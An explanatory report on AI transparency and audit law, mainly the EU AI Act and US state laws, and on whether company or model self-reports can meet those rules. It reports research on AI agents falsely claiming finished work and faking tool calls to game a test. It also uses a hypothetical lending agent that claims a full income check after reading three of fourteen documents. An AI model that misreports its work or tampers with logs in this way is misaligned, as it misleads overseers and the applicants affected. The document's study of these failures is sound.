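# Transparency and Audit Requirements for AI, and Whether Self-Reporting Can Meet Them

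## What do transparency, auditability and self-reporting mean for AI systems?

Transparency and audit requirements for AI are rules, some in law and some in voluntary codes, that require companies to document their AI systems, explain what the systems do and open them to inspection. Companies supply much of the evidence themselves, in documents about their products. A newer source is the AI system itself, which can write an account of its own work. A company may then keep that account on file as proof that the work took place.

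### What a language model is and what training rewards

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers train it on a very large number of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its "weights", the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. The model's later output depends on the patterns that these adjustments leave in the weights. That output is hard to explain because no programmer chose the patterns and people can read them only with difficulty.

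Developers then train the model further, usually with some reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt and receives a score, called the reward. Over many rounds, it produces the kinds of response that score well more often. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that a single reward has to combine correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' tastes, which can favour shortcuts. For instance, some training data rewards a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

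Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves results on hard problems. The text reads like an explanation, but it may be incorrect.

A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a file reader or a web browser, and let it plan and act in repeated steps towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and content filters. An inspector who tests only the model therefore hasn't tested the full system that customers use.

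### Three properties that come apart

Transparency means making information about an AI system available to users, regulators or the public. A system is auditable if it and its records let an outsider test claims about it against evidence. Explainability is the degree to which someone can correctly tell a person the reasons for a system's output. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses transparency to answer "what happened", explainability to answer "how", and interpretability to answer "why". The definition of explainability above covers both "how" and "why".

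*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) argues that an auditor can check a system against a standard even if the system is neither transparent nor explainable, as long as documentation, logs and traceable data exist. It adds that both properties make the auditor's work easier. Actual systems can have some of the three properties (transparency, explainability and auditability) without the others, and which ones they have varies.

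In January 2026 the social network X published the code behind its "for you" feed, and its owner, Elon Musk, called this a victory for transparency. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports the objections. A language model now ranks the posts, and X released neither that model nor its training data, so outsiders can test very little with what it published. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. X also removed the weightings it had disclosed in 2023, when a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the 2023 release also lacked the models that determined the ranking, which the company had trained on user data and could not release.

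Published information can also fail to explain a result to the person it concerns. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, bases its new credit score on twelve criteria and advertises it as completely transparent. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, has collected complaints from people whose rating fell even though they believed their finances had not changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints suggest that knowing the general method did not tell these people why they received their own result, though they do not prove that nobody could explain the score.

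The Apple Card had the opposite problem. In November 2019 customers complained that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands, and one reported that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found, using regression analysis, that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also name the factors, such as income, debt and missed payments, behind its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. The regulator could therefore audit the system and get explanations of its decisions, but customers had little insight into the system or its decisions. Federal law required the bank to give applicants reasons when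 it refused them credit, but not when it approved them with a low limit.

Auditability without explainability is common among AI agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review folders of files and recorded every action. Anyone can use these records to list the files an agent never opened, but the records can't establish why it didn't open them. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded the appearance of finished work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that every claim to have done the work was true, so the model learned only to make the claim.

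### Company reports and model reports

A company self-report is a statement by a developer or deployer about its own systems. A developer builds the model, and a deployer, such as a bank, puts it to use. When developers release a new model, they commonly publish a system card, which sets out the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Some also publish a model spec, which describes how they intend the model to behave.

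A spec states what a developer intends, and Chan observes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a developer could answer public criticism by rewriting the spec without changing the model. He wants developers to publish evidence that their models follow the spec, but concedes that this evidence could also contain mistakes or misrepresentation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) more bluntly describe companies as "checking their own homework". They write that outsiders who read only public documents can rarely establish the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

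A model self-report is a statement by an AI model about its own behaviour, reasoning, goals or nature. One example is the summary an agent writes at the end of a task. Another is a confession, in which the model lists where its main answer broke instructions or rules. A developer or user requests the confession after that answer. The model generates self-reports the same way it generates other text, not through a separate mechanism that copies them from a log.

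Company reports and model summaries need separate treatment because they go wrong for different reasons. A company has staff who can check the facts, a commercial interest in how the facts look, and lawyers who worry about false statements. The threat of a fine can change what it discloses. Errors in a model's summary come from training and from the limits of what the model can detect about itself, so a fine can change the summary only if the company retrains the model or checks its work.

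A company's self-reporting can also cover its models' self-reporting. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents that it directs) without verifying them. Anyone who uses the score to judge how far to believe a model's reports is relying on the company.

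### A skipped income check

Lenders are using AI agents in more of the mortgage process, which is helping them cut application times, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). Suppose a lender gives an agent an application with fourteen income documents, including payslips, bank statements and tax returns, and instructs it to check the applicant's stated income against all of them. The agent opens three, finds that their figures match the stated income, and reports that it has verified the income against the documents supplied.

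The lender is invented, but the behaviour is well documented. Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models through five review tasks, 1,140 runs in all, with folders small enough for every model to read in full. In 67.9% of runs, the agent failed to open at least one file, even though a file counted as opened if a single line of it reached the model. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review. In another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

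Those tasks involved code, project plans and mathematical proofs. The team made them demanding, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rate for fourteen payslips and statements could be much lower. Everyday work still gives some cause for concern. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Their count includes all kinds of misdescription, not only skipped work.

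The agent's report goes first to the lender, where a loan officer reads it or another agent uses it as input for the next step. Yang and colleagues observe that such a report often becomes the main account of what happened, because few people follow an agent's individual actions. If the lender then tells an investor or an examiner that it verifies every applicant's income, it is making a company self-report based on a model self-report, and the listener cannot tell this from the statement.

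The model's developer is further removed from the case and learns of it only if the lender complains or the developer's own monitoring detects the behaviour. Any system card that includes the case will count it only as part of a percentage.

Finally, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve are already asking banks hard questions about AI. An examiner who asks this lender such questions may receive a description of its controls, the developer's system card and perhaps the agent's report. The best evidence is a log of the three files the agent opened, which the lender may not have kept.

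### Four ways the report can fail

When the model writes its report, it may not have the information that it skipped anything. On a long task, the surrounding software often condenses earlier steps to save space, and the summary can leave out a failed attempt to open a file. A subagent may also have skipped the step. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can then faithfully report a mistaken judgment. When OpenAI tested confessions, nearly all the violations that the model failed to confess came from this kind of confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not registered its mistake. Training for candour does not help much when the model is unaware of what it did wrong.

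A model can also make a claim that conflicts with its own judgment at the time of reporting. Xiao and colleagues call this an "honesty bug" when the claim is explicit and the setting requires faithful communication. For a proposition *p*, such as "the agent checked all fourteen documents", *S*(*j*, *p*) is the stance on *p* in the model's judgment and *S*(*y*, *p*) is the stance in its output, with 1 for affirming and 0 for denying. There is a bug when the two values differ. If the chain of thought includes the remark that eleven documents remain unread, but the agent reports to the lender that it checked all fourteen, then *S*(*j*, *p*) is 0 and *S*(*y*, *p*) is 1.

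The lender may not have the evidence needed to apply the definition. The researchers accept only the original chain of thought as direct evidence of a model's judgment, and even then they have to assume that it represents the judgment accurately. Some providers supply only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. With just the log and the report, the lender can prove that the report is false but cannot tell whether the model knew it was false. The repair depends on this, because the fault may lie in the record-keeping around the model if it did not know, and in its training if it did. The definition also leaves out omissions, which Smyth and colleagues count as misleading. Counting them suits the lender better, because a report that does not mention the eleven unread documents does much the same damage as one that says they were read.

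Sometimes information goes unreported because nobody asks for it. The lender's form might have a field for the income figure but none for the documents read, and a confession exists only if someone requests it. The public can also lack information about companies' systems and decisions. Chan finds behaviours in published specs that have no clear matching test in the system card, and Apple Card customers with low limits had no legal claim to reasons. Asking does not guarantee disclosure either, since the prompts in the file-review study did ask the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

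Finally, someone may alter or withhold a report that was accurate when the model wrote it. For example, the agent may note that it left eleven documents unopened, but the lender's software may show only a green tick. The developer may publish only an average that hides the case, or keep the case confidential. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of these systems should stay confidential, which makes it hard to tell when a developer is withholding something improperly. The agent itself can also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents tried to game a security test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, so the logs of those runs were no better protected from tampering than the agents' reports.

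AI rules may require the lender to publish a description of its system, keep records, give an applicant reasons or let an inspector run tests. An accurate line about eleven unread documents would partly meet one or two of these requirements and would not help with the others. The question is which requirements a self-report, from a company or a model, can meet alone, which it can help to meet, and which it cannot meet however accurate it is.

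## What do current AI rules require companies to disclose, record and open to inspection?

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has the most detailed disclosure, record-keeping and inspection requirements, which it divides between deployers and providers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The heaviest duties concern two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as recruitment and exam scoring, and Annex I lists the product laws, such as those on medical devices, that bring AI inside a product under the same rules.

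The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan as a high-risk use. If the lender with the fourteen income documents operated in the EU, its agent would probably count as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory tasks, and the agent's provider could argue that checking payslips is one. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and evaluating an applicant's income comes close to profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must still write down its reasoning, and under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) national authorities should be able to request it.

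### The dates after the 2026 amendments

That regulation, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The timetable is now as follows:

- Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks, have had duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.
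- Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or looking at AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers with content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.
- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.
- The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

National enforcement may lag behind even these dates. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance.

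The high-risk rules apply to a system that reaches the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If a provider sells even one unit before that date, later units of the same type are also exempt while the design stays substantially the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lending agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. But providers often replace an agent's underlying language model, and it is unclear under the amendments whether that counts as a significant design change.

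### Documentation, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale. Under the amended wording, reproduced from the official text in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the file must "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" and give authorities the information they need to assess this. Annex IV requires the file to cover at least the system's purpose and versions, its general logic and main design choices, the origin of the training data, the arrangements for human oversight, the expected accuracy and the foreseeable risks. The provider must also include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and keep the file for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

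Most of this documentation concerns decisions people made before the system had customers. A language model can help draft it, but the model's weights don't reliably record which datasets the company rejected or who signed a test report, so those facts have to come from the company's own records.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to finding situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who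 verified the result.

No such list exists for a lending agent, so it is unclear whether the law requires its log to show which of the fourteen documents it opened. The article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and if the purpose is to check documents, file accesses are the obvious events to record. A provider might still argue that a time stamp, the result and the loan officer's name are enough. Harmonised standards could settle the point, but they have been delayed, which is one reason for the postponement.

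Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the other records that financial services law requires. This matters for mortgages because a dispute over a loan can easily begin after six months.

Article 13 also requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the foreseeable conditions that can make it fail, how staff should oversee it, and how to collect and interpret the logs. If a provider's own tests show that its agent claims to have done full reviews when it has not, the provider should disclose this to the lender in the instructions.

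### Where providers may assess themselves

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements above. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed use except biometrics and include credit scoring (point 5), to a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy, states that this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", which is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

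Internal control has three steps, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation. None of these steps requires anyone to repeat a test. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which is a self-report with legal force. A credit-scoring system can therefore go on sale before any outsider has seen evidence that it complies.

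Biometric systems can face a stricter procedure. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider applies to a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body continues its surveillance afterwards. It can demand further tests or run its own and, as a last resort, obtain access to the trained model. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose internal control instead.

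AI in regulated products undergoes the assessment required by the law governing the product. The 2026 amendments clarify that a manufacturer legally allowed to assess itself does not lose that option just because the product contains high-risk AI, provided it has applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements.

National authorities can still demand the file after a self-assessment. Fines for breaches of providers' duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. For prohibited practices, the ceiling is €35 million or 7%.

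### What the public and affected people can learn

Article 50 applies regardless of a system's level of risk. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless the context makes it obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). They must provide this information clearly, no later than the first interaction. Providers of generative AI systems must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read.

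Deployers have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and to tell people when a system is analysing their emotions. In 高's example, a shop that reads customers' faces to choose advertisements for them would have to put up a visible notice. In the first round, more than 180 organisations signed the code of practice on marking AI-generated content.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision, and of the decision's main elements. A person can claim this right when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer owes the explanation, so a person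 refused a loan would ask the lender, not the company that trained the model.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Data protection law already provides part of that right for credit decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that it entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated credit assessment. Article 86 adds most where a human makes the decision with an AI system's help.

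It is debatable whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. As written, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part. An applicant could argue that a system only needs to be listed in Annex III. A bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

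### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 53 requires the company that trained the lender's underlying model to document it, including the training process and evaluation results, and to give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must also give businesses that build on the model a narrower set of information about its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Most open-source models are exempt from all of these duties except the public summary.

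Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour (adversarial testing). They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

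These articles are short, so most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Under the 2026 amendments, following such a code creates no legal presumption of compliance, although providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires signatories to adopt a general risk-management framework and then send the AI Office a Model Report for each model.

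The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a signatory acting in good faith can take up to fifteen more business days if it sends an interim version. The report describes the model, its expected uses and its safeguards, gives the evaluation results, and justifies the decision to release the model. Signatories must update it when something material changes, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

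The report must also contain the model spec, if the company has one. According to Chan, a signatory probably has to document how well a model follows its spec where the behaviour bears on a systemic risk. This covers non-deception, because the Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but not obedience to the law, because the Code does not list a model's failure to obey the law as one. The lender's agent made a false claim, but a case involving a few unread payslips falls far short of manipulation on a systemic scale, so the AI Office would probably never learn of it from the report.

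Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similarly safe to another model that has already gone through the process or they searched early and publicly for qualified evaluators and found none.

Deadlines for the first report of a serious incident depend on the harm, and each starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
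- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which the model copies out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

All of these reports depend on someone inside the company being answerable for them. The EU's GPAI Code of Practice has a commitment on this, which separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment and treats the division of these roles as the part most in need of clarification.

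### Powers to question, inspect and fine

For general-purpose models, regulators normally rely on company documents and inspect the model only in limited circumstances. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the information it received is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. It must first consult the board of member-state representatives.

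The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand source code, weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model when it evaluates a model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for other levels too. Evaluators may inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which presumably stops a company from learning the test and preparing its model for it. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider their ownership, their staff and any contracts with model providers over at least the previous twelve months.

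In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines on providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The grounds in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and refusing access to the model. A company that asked its model what had happened and forwarded a wrong answer unchecked would itself have supplied incorrect information, and would find it hard to argue that it had not been negligent.

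The amendments also gave the AI Office powers over some complete systems, chiefly those in which one company develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, AI Office officials may enter business premises, copy records, and order a company to retain data or provide access to the system. They may also ask staff for explanations and record the answers. With access to the system, they could also enter prompts into the model, but only the company can be fined for a wrong answer.

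Under these powers, a company may decline a simple request for information, but any reply it gives must be correct. It must answer a request made by formal decision, and can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it doesn't. The lender in the example would mostly deal with national financial supervisors instead, because they still oversee credit systems that financial institutions provide.

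### The United States and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

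SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

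New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an independent audit, so a developer can comply with both laws through its own reports alone, as long as they are true.

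An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models until July. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare the framework's terms with those of the state laws.

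South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's approach but has much lower penalties. Companies must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used for loan screening. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, keep records of that work and be prepared to explain the final output, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. They must explain these only as far as is technically feasible, which gives operators that cannot explain their models a defence that Article 86 of the EU Act does not explicitly offer. The science ministry can investigate suspected breaches. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose them.

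### Which duties a model's own statement could meet

The table's last column shows whether an accurate statement that the model writes about itself could fulfil the duty.

| Duty | Who must produce the evidence | Who may check it | Could a model's own statement meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (EU Art. 11; from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider | National authorities; a notified body where one takes part | No. It concerns design decisions, data and signed tests |
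| Automatic logs (Art. 12; same dates) | Provider builds the logging; provider and deployer keep the logs | National authorities | No. A statement can be one entry in the log |
| Instructions for use (Art. 13; same dates) | Provider | Deployers and national authorities | No. Accuracy figures need tests |
| Conformity assessment (Art. 43; needed once the high-risk rules apply) | Provider, or a notified body for some systems | National authorities, after sale | No |
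| Notice that the user faces an AI (Art. 50; since August 2026) | Provider | Users; national authorities or the AI Office | Yes, as the notice. It does not prove that every user receives one |
| Machine-readable marks (Art. 50; since August 2026, older systems since December 2026) | Provider | National authorities or the AI Office | No. Software must be able to detect the mark |
| Explanation of a decision (Art. 86; start date disputed) | Deployer | The affected person; authorities and courts | In part, if the deployer has checked it |
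| Model documentation (Art. 53; enforceable since August 2026) | Model provider | AI Office; in part, companies that build on the model | No |
| Evaluations and incident reports (Art. 55 and the Code; enforceable since August 2026) | Model provider, with outside evaluators under the Code | AI Office | No. It can alert the company to an incident |
| Answers and access on demand (Arts. 91 and 92; since August 2026) | Model provider | AI Office and its appointed experts | No |
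| Risk frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports (SB 53 since January 2026; RAISE from January 2027) | Large developers | State agencies and attorneys general; the public for what is published | No. It can alert the company to an incident |
| Access before release (US framework, June 2026) | Developers, voluntarily | Federal government | No |
| Notice and explanation (South Korea; since January 2026) | Operators of the service | Science ministry | The notice, yes. The explanation, in part |

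The requirement to tell users they are dealing with an AI is the only one that self-reporting can clearly meet. The statement "I am an AI system" is true whenever an AI system produces it, regardless of what the model did earlier or whether it can detect its own mistakes. Users also need no further evidence to benefit from it.

The provider must design the system to tell people, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. A chatbot that discloses this only when asked does so too late, and a chatbot may deny being an AI if a deployer has instructed it to pose as a human employee. A fixed on-screen notice avoids both problems. A provider that relies on the model to give the notice would need test results to show an authority that it does so reliably.

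For logs, Article 12 requires "automatic" recording but does not state that the record must be independent of the model. Suppose the lender's software prompts the agent after every step to write down what it has just done, then stores the text. A provider could call that automatic. But if the agent wrote that it had opened all fourteen documents, the log would record only that claim. The article exists to make the system's functioning traceable, so the independence requirement follows more from its purpose than from its wording. The forthcoming standards would be the natural place to state it. They would also have to deal with agents that fake tool calls, as in the METR investigation, since a log can be separate from the agent's report and still contain entries the agent made up.

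Technical documentation has to be independent of the model's account, though not of the company, since the provider writes it. Its facts come from datasets, design decisions and tests that exist whether or not the model can describe them. The provider can still include model self-reports in the file as something it has measured. For example, if it compares its agent's summaries with the logs of a thousand test cases, it should report the share of false summaries among the accuracy figures.

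An explanation under Article 86 falls in between. The lender's agent could draft one, but the role of the AI system in the decision includes what the loan officer did with the agent's report, and the agent may have no information about that. Its draft might also repeat its claim to have verified the income, which would give the applicant a false account of how the lender reached its decision. Whether a model can correctly state the reasons for its own output is a separate problem.

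A Californian developer could discover a reportable incident from a model's confession that it had evaded its monitoring, and SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would then start to run. The law does not require developers to ask their models for confessions, so a company that wants to avoid triggering the deadline has a reason not to ask.

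## When do regulators in other fields accept self-reports?

A company might avoid asking its model for confessions so that no reporting deadline starts. Regulators in other fields have dealt with this incentive for decades. Tax offices and environmental agencies, for example, depend on people and companies to report facts that may cost them money. Brundage and colleagues write that relying on companies to assess themselves has a "checkered track record" in many industries. The record is much better in some fields than in others, and much of the difference comes from what the regulator can find out without the report.

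### When reporting pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a violator gains by reporting. In their theory, an authority examines people with probability *p* and fines the violators it finds *s*. A violator who reports first pays a smaller amount *r* and avoids the examination. Staying silent costs *p* × *s* on average, so a violator who cares only about the average cost will report if *r* ≤ *ps*.

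Suppose the full fine is $10 million. If the regulator detects 5% of violations, a firm that stays silent pays $0.5 million on average, so reporting saves it money only if reporting costs less than that. If the regulator detects 40%, reporting saves money at any cost below $4 million. A regulator that charged $2 million for a reported violation would get reports from firms that face 40% detection but not from those that face 5%. Raising the full fine could also make reporting more attractive, but only up to the amount a firm can pay.

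Self-reporting saves the regulator money without making violations more attractive. If 100 of 1,000 firms break a rule and each examination costs $50,000, a regulator that examines 40% of the firms spends $20 million without self-reporting. If it offers a $4 million fine to violators that report themselves, all 100 come forward, and it spends $18 million examining 40% of the other 900 firms. Violators still pay the same on average, so the offer gives firms no new reason to break the rule.

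The regulator still has to examine firms that report nothing, even though in this simple version all of them are innocent. If it stopped, *ps* would be zero and no firm would pay anything to report. If examinations miss a violator with probability *q*, the threshold falls to *p*(1 − *q*)*s*. With a 40% chance of examination and half of all violators missed, firms would pay at most $2 million to report.

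In some settings, self-reports don't reduce the monitoring needed. Police officers posted at a roadside have to stay there even if some drivers admit to speeding. Similarly, a lender whose software compares every agent's report with the file log runs the same comparison whether or not the agent admits to skipping a document.

Kaplow and Shavell also consider why violators in practice don't report themselves. The discount may be too small, or the violator may think detection is unlikely. A firm may not know that it has broken a rule, for instance because it doesn't realise that the law regulates a chemical it uses. A discount can only lead that firm to report if it also gives the firm a reason to check for violations.

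### Tax returns and other people's records

The US tax authority, the IRS, measures how accurate self-reports are by auditing a random sample of tax returns. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), gives the results for 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers misreported about 1% of income when third parties, such as employers, had also given the IRS substantial information about it, and about 55% when third parties had given little or none.

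An employer reports wages to both the worker and the IRS, so a computer can find the mismatch if the worker reports a lower figure. Nobody sends the IRS a record of what a plumber's customers paid in cash. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, *p*, the probability of detection, is high for the wages and low for the cash.

Third-party records may not explain the whole difference. Johnson points out in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that employers also withhold tax from wages. Withholding leaves workers less to gain from a false figure. Self-employed people also have more to calculate and more chances to get it wrong. GAO found that about 65% of sole proprietors understated their business income, by $13,500 on average, but 7.5% overstated it, by $3,500 on average, which would normally have raised their tax. The IRS can't clearly separate evasion from honest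 mistakes, so the 55% includes both.

Danish data show the same contrast. *Unwilling or unable to cheat* describes an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, in which the authorities thoroughly audited a random half. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported 95% of all Danish income, these figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2%. That low rate mostly reflects reporting by employers and banks rather than the accuracy of taxpayers' own reports.

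Even random audits miss much of the tax that people underreport. When the IRS adjusts for what its best examiners would have found in every case, its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO reports that IRS officials do not know whether the adjustment is too high or too low. The audit sample has also shrunk, from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to a planned 4,000 a year. Johnson notes that the 2022 projection of a $696 billion total tax gap still uses audits from 2014 to 2016, and that the IRS delayed the update due in autumn 2025.

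### Environmental violations

A polluter often has to search for its own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points in Texas for leaks. A firm may search less because searching also creates evidence. A court can order employees to testify about the results, and internal documents can end up with the regulator.

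The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to counter this with its Audit Policy, which began in 1995. Fines have two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that recovers what the firm gained by not complying. A firm that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part (EPA, 2021). Among other things, it must disclose the violation promptly and before the government or a plaintiff finds it, correct it, and prevent a repeat. If the firm meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic search, the gravity part is reduced by 75%. The policy therefore gives firms an extra reason to look for violations.

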